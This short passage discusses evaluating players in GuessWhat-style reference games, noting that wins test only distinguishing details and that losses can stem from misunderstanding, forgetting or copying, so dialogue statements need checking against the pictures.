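Each game also tests only the details that separate the candidates, so a player can win and still be wrong about everything else in the picture. With 20 objects to choose from, five well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough in principle to identify one, since $2^5 = 32$. People playing GuessWhat asked 5.2 questions on average.

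A loss is just as hard to interpret, because a player may describe its own pictures correctly but misunderstand its partner, forget an earlier description or copy a guess. To separate these causes, someone has to check the statements in the conversation against the pictures, including in games the players won.
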